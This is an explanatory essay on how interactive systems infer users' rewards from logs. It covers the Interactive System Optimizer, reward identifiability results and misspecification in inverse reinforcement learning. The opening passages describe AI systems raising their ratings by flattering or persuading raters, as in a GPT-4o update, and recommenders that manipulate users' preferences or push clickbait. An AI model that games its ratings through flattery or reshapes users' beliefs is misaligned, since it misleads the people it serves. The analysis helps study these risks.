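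Judging a system by the user's final preferences resembles ordinary training on human ratings, because people rate an answer after reading it. The system can then get higher ratings by persuading or flattering the rater, as the GPT-4o update did.

A system that optimizes for the user's initial preferences may still change them while pursuing the original goal, though this approach seems safer because later changes don't affect the score. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

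Shortening the planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. A recommender that looks only one step ahead can't benefit from a slow conversion like Bob's, but it will choose clickbait, which gets a good reaction now and makes users trust its recommendations less later. A longer horizon would let it account for that loss of trust, but would also make slower kinds of manipulation worthwhile. For a simple class of problems with one irreversible change, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system maximizing moment-by-moment reward will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the changed user can get a higher average reward.

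The strictest option in the table requires every version of the user to be at least as well off as without the system. This rules out converting Bob, because his original self would object, but it also rules out much ordinary persuasion and teaching. Applying this option requires specifying what would happen without the system. For a search engine that people have used for years, "doing nothing" could mean leaving it as it is, but the existing version has already shaped what they expect and want.

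Within a round, ISO serves the users' initial preferences. It infers the reward again in the next round, which lets it follow later changes but doesn't necessarily undo harmful ones. If an early redesign turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, his next session will show that he wants conspiracy theories, and ISO will provide them.

Changing preferences also make the logs harder to interpret. If people behave differently after a redesign, they may be pursuing the same reward in a new system, or they may want something new. ISO assumes that the reward stays the same within each log. Pooling logs from several rounds could preserve useful evidence, but it extends that assumption to the whole period.

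Even direct questions leave some of this ambiguity. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied how people's answers to moral dilemmas vary over time and found that the patterns of change differed between participants. A system has reason to update the reward if someone has reconsidered their view, but to average over several answers if they are just inconsistent. Kanwal and Tran propose controlling how a system influences preferences, instead of only satisfying current ones, and favouring changes that people endorse on reflection. For Bob, that would mean judging whether his new beliefs came from good evidence, which the system can't infer from his clicks.

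## How much must be known in advance

Li and colleagues write that the Interactive System Optimizer (ISO) can infer an objective "regardless of prior knowledge". They mean that nobody has to write the objective by hand. Handwritten objectives are easy to get wrong. BLEU, for instance, rates a translation by comparing it with a reference translation, but it works badly for dialogue because very different replies can all be good.

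In this sense the claim is correct, since ISO infers from the log which pages are valuable. But Li and colleagues go too far when they write in their conclusion that the method works "without any domain knowledge", because a log alone doesn't determine a reward.

### What the designer still supplies

ISO's input includes the states, the actions, the transition function and the discount factor. The transition function is the easiest to supply, because the designers run the system and can count how often each action led to each page.

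Choosing the states takes more thought. Suppose someone looks up a museum's opening hours. ISO gives a page the same reward on every visit, so the optimizer would increase the reward by sending this person back to the opening hours repeatedly. To prevent this, the designer has to realize that the state must include what the person has already read.

The designer faces a similar choice with the features. In the simulation with 64 states, every state had its own weight. This requires no knowledge of the pages, but the algorithm cannot use what it learns about one page's reward to estimate another's. If pages on the same topic share a weight, the algorithm can estimate the reward of a page that nobody has visited, but someone has to group the pages by topic first.

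The designer also needs a view on how well users pursue their goals, whether those goals stay the same, and what users' actions mean. ISO assumes an answer to all three. Li and colleagues cite research in behavioural economics to support the assumption that users maximize a reward. This knowledge is about people in general rather than search engines, but it still cannot be learned from logs.

### Three explanations of one session

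In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$.

Suppose someone on a start page types a query instead of opening the menu, then clicks a guide instead of an advertisement. At least three kinds of user would do this:

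| User | Reward for the query and the guide | Reward for the menu and the advertisement | Rule for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 each | 0 each | Take the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 each | 0 each | Take the action with the lowest reward |
| Habitual | 0 each | 0 each | Always type the query and click the guide |

All three explanations predict the session perfectly, but they call for different systems. The rational user would like to reach the guide sooner, while the habitual user doesn't care. The anti-rational user loses 2 in this session and would be better off if the guide disappeared.

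More data won't show whether the user is rational, anti-rational or acting from habit. If the designers move the guide to the bottom of the page and the user scrolls down to it, a rational user may be scrolling because they want the guide, an anti-rational user because they dislike it, and a habitual user because scrolling is part of the habit. In general, reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment. This makes the problem worse than the usual ambiguity about rewards, which new environments can reduce.

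Without any assumption about the planner, every reward fits the log. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how large the resulting loss could be. Suppose the guide and the advertisement are each worth between −1 and 1, and the system must choose which to serve. Always serving the guide could lose 2 compared with the better choice. Serving each half the time could still lose 1, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

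Preferring the simplest explanation may not rule out the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The three explanations add very little to that description. The habitual one, for example, is just the behaviour plus a reward of zero. They are therefore among the simplest explanations available, at least in a programming language where such basic operations are short.

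Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a real person is longer than these three, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this only as a conjecture. It could be wrong if the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour itself works by planning for a reward, because the sensible account would then be about as short as any other. Even then, simplicity wouldn't distinguish it from its mirror image, because reversing both signs takes only a few extra characters.

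### Assumptions that rule out the strange explanations

People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. The two researchers call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few modest ones will be enough to infer what someone wants.

The Boltzmann model with a positive $\beta$ assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption excludes the anti-rational user and is easy to accept for a search engine, since most people who search want to find something. The impossibility result therefore shows that ISO needs an assumption about rationality to infer the reward from the log, not that it will infer the wrong reward.

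The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, but many are systematic. For example, people may click the top link just because it is at the top. One remedy is to learn such biases from tasks where the researchers already know the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that uses these tasks to fit a model of how people behave, including a 2019 method that trains a neural network to imitate their planning. The paper itself proposes learning to map behaviour directly to rewards, without a model of the user.

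Suppose testers have to find a fact that appears on two equally good pages, and 73% of them click the upper link. A Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ would infer that the upper page is worth 1 more than the lower one. Since the researchers know the pages are equally good, they can attribute the difference to the link's position. If 73% of real users then click the upper of two links, the corrected model infers that they value both pages equally. This method requires researchers to know the rewards for some tasks, and it assumes that people have the same biases in a test as at home.

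How someone reaches a decision can also be evidence of their reward. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has strong cards, Bob is playing confidently, and Alice calls his bet. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might reveal which information she used, provided the reader knew what the variables stood for, but a search log contains no such record of how users reach their decisions.

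### What a second environment adds

Once the designer has settled on a model of the user's rationality, watching the same users in different environments can narrow down the reward. Take the earlier system in which action $a$ leads to page P with probability 0.9, action $b$ leads to page R with probability 0.1, and both otherwise lead to an empty page worth 0. Suppose that users are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ and pick $a$ 65% of the time. Then $a$ is worth about 0.6 more than $b$:

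$$0.9P - 0.1R = 0.6.$$

The true values, $P = 1$ and $R = 3$, satisfy this equation, but so do $P = 2/3$ and $R = 0$. Now suppose that in a second layout each action reaches its page half the time, and users pick $a$ only 27% of the time. This gives

$$0.5P - 0.5R = -1,$$

and only $P = 1$ and $R = 3$ satisfy both equations. The layouts have to differ in the right way, though. If the second one had simply halved both original probabilities, users' choices would have led to the first equation again.

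The same percentages also fit anti-rational users for whom P is worth −1 and R is worth −3. A second environment helps only after the designer has ruled out such users.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, solve the general case for users who maximize their reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. The bonus has weight $\lambda$ and makes these users choose much as Boltzmann-rational users do. Pick any numbers $v(s)$, one for each state. Then the reward

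$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

leads to exactly the observed policy $\pi$. With 64 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 256 numbers. The policy provides three independent probabilities per state, or 192 in total, which leaves 64 numbers free.

Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment removes this freedom, except for a constant added to every reward, if the two environments are different enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into one that a computer can check. For $n$ states and $k$ actions, it is

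$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

The $2n$ columns stand for the unknown values of the $n$ states in each of the two environments. The rank is the number of independent equations, and it can't exceed $2n-1$ because the constant can't be inferred from behaviour. The condition held in all 100 of Rolland and colleagues' tests with randomly generated environments. It also held on a grid of 100 squares where moves had a random outcome 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other.

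ISO's reward depends only on the state, so it has fewer unknowns. According to Rolland and colleagues, one environment can be enough to identify such a reward if the actions have different enough effects. The system with pages P and R doesn't meet this condition because its users make only one choice. All these results also assume the observer knows the users' exact choice probabilities in every state, while a log gives only estimates. If two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimates can cause large errors in the reward.

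Two groups of users with different discount factors can take the place of two environments, because they weigh immediate and later rewards differently. But the designer has to know how patient each group is. In a toy problem from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), the researchers found a different reward for every pair of discount factors they tried, and each reward explained the behaviour of two experts. About 40% of these rewards transferred badly to new tasks.

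No number of environments is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something that nobody can influence, such as the weather, because users' choices don't show how much they enjoy sunshine for its own sake. Often this doesn't matter, because a designer can predict what users will do without knowing it. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent. Four experts, each in a different pattern of wind, weren't enough to identify the reward, but they were enough to plan well for any other pattern. In general, the inferred reward is sure to work in a new environment exactly when watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. The overview *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that such transfer is possible if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent.

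Domain knowledge can also make up for missing data. In a 400-state model of a firm's investments, two environments gave a rank of 552, below the required 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment. With this restriction, the same two environments were enough to identify the reward exactly.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that a learner who can set any transition function for the environment needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as possible. The paper also gives an algorithm for finding the reward, whereas the theorem on revealing environments only proves that such an environment exists.

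Combining ISO's logs from several rounds can produce wrong estimates if the reward changes between rounds. Suppose that R's value falls from 3 to 1 before the second layout appears. Users then pick each action half the time, and the two equations give $P = R = 0.75$. These values fit both logs perfectly but are wrong for both periods.

### When the model of the user is slightly wrong

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how much a small mistake can distort the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study an algorithm that assumes one model of the user while the data come from another. They consider the inferred reward acceptable if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or at least has the same best policies.

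Assuming the wrong value of $\beta$ is a common mistake, but it is harmless if $\beta$ is the same everywhere. If the algorithm assumes that $\beta$ is 2 when it is really 1, all the inferred differences in reward are half their true size, but the ranking stays the same. But if one page is confusing and halves its users' $\beta$, a difference in reward of 2 there will look like a difference of 1.

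Other mistakes, such as a wrong discount factor, can be much worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. They prove that even the slightest error in the discount factor can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more, at which the two rewards are largely unrelated.

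An error of 0.01 in the assumed discount factor can reverse a predicted preference. Suppose a user with a discount factor of 0.9 can have page X, worth 89.5, now or page Y, worth 100, one step later. The delay reduces Y's value to 90, so with $\beta = 1$ the user picks Y 62% of the time. An algorithm that knows Y's reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values the delayed Y at 91. To explain the 62%, it infers that X is worth 90.5. Suppose a redesign then offers Y immediately, but only 90% of the time, and otherwise shows an empty page. The user still prefers Y, by 90 to 89.5, but the algorithm predicts a preference for X, by 90.5 to 90.

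Small errors in the transition function can do just as much damage. Designers know how their system behaves, but users act on how they expect it to behave. If users wrongly believe that a button will delete their work, they will avoid it, and the algorithm will infer that they don't want what the button actually does.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. A user who picks a page 50.1% of the time and one who picks it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences but behave almost identically. With 10,000 sessions, chance typically shifts the observed share by about half a percentage point, more than enough to confuse the two. The mistake does little harm here, since neither user has a strong preference. The distance doesn't reflect this because it rescales rewards to the same size before comparing them.

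These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate note that they might not hold if the designer can exclude the most troublesome rewards in advance. Excluding them would again take knowledge of the task, and the designer would have to be careful not to exclude the true reward. They recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other kinds of data.

### People who are still learning what they like

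Most of these models also assume that users already know what they want. But someone new to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from such a person's choices under two assumptions.

The weaker assumption is that the person's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks to zero. The observer can then predict the best option well by naming whatever the person chose last. But no method can guarantee a good estimate of the whole reward, because someone who settles on thrillers may never show whether they prefer comedies to documentaries. If the service lost its thrillers, the observer wouldn't know which of the two to offer instead.

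The stronger assumption is that the person's estimates approach the true rewards while their choices stay Boltzmann-rational. The person then keeps choosing every genre from time to time, and the observer can infer each genre's reward from how often it is chosen. The observer still has to know $\beta$ and the sum of all the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks to zero.

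### What each method is given, learns and assumes

ISO's claim to need no domain knowledge is therefore true of the objective but not of the rest of the method. ISO may still be better than writing the objective by hand, because listing a system's pages is often easier than deciding what each is worth, and "people usually choose what they prefer" is a safer assumption than "more clicks are better". However, anyone can read a hand-written objective and dispute it. A wrong assumption about users is harder to notice, because the inferred reward may still fit the log perfectly.

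Of the other methods, interaction-grounded learning comes closest to learning what users' signals mean, but its original version requires feedback that depends only on whether the user is satisfied.

In the table, "given" means the designer supplies the item, "learned" means the method estimates it from data, and "assumed" means the method relies on it without checking. A dash means the method doesn't model it.

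| Method | Reward | States or features | Dynamics | User's rationality | Stable reward | Meaning of signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive System Optimizer | learned | given | given | assumed | assumed within each log | assumed |
| Policy teaching | learned in part | given | given | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | learned | given | given | assumed | assumed | assumed |
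| Helper that commits first | learned | given | given | assumed, but can learn $\beta$ | assumed | assumed |
| Guided Dialog Policy Learning | learned from clerks | given | given as a simulated user | assumed of clerks | assumed | given |
| Adversarial user model for recommendation | learned | given | learned | assumed | can vary with past clicks | assumed |
| Interaction-grounded learning | learned | actions given | – | – | assumed | learned, if random actions mostly fail |
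| Forward and inverse optimization of a device | learned | given | learned | assumed | assumed | given |
| Chatbot trained on hearts | learned, with given weights | learned | – | – | assumed | assumed |
| Cursor's Tab | given | learned | – | – | assumed between updates | given |
| Counterfactual agent | learned | given | given | – | assumed | given |
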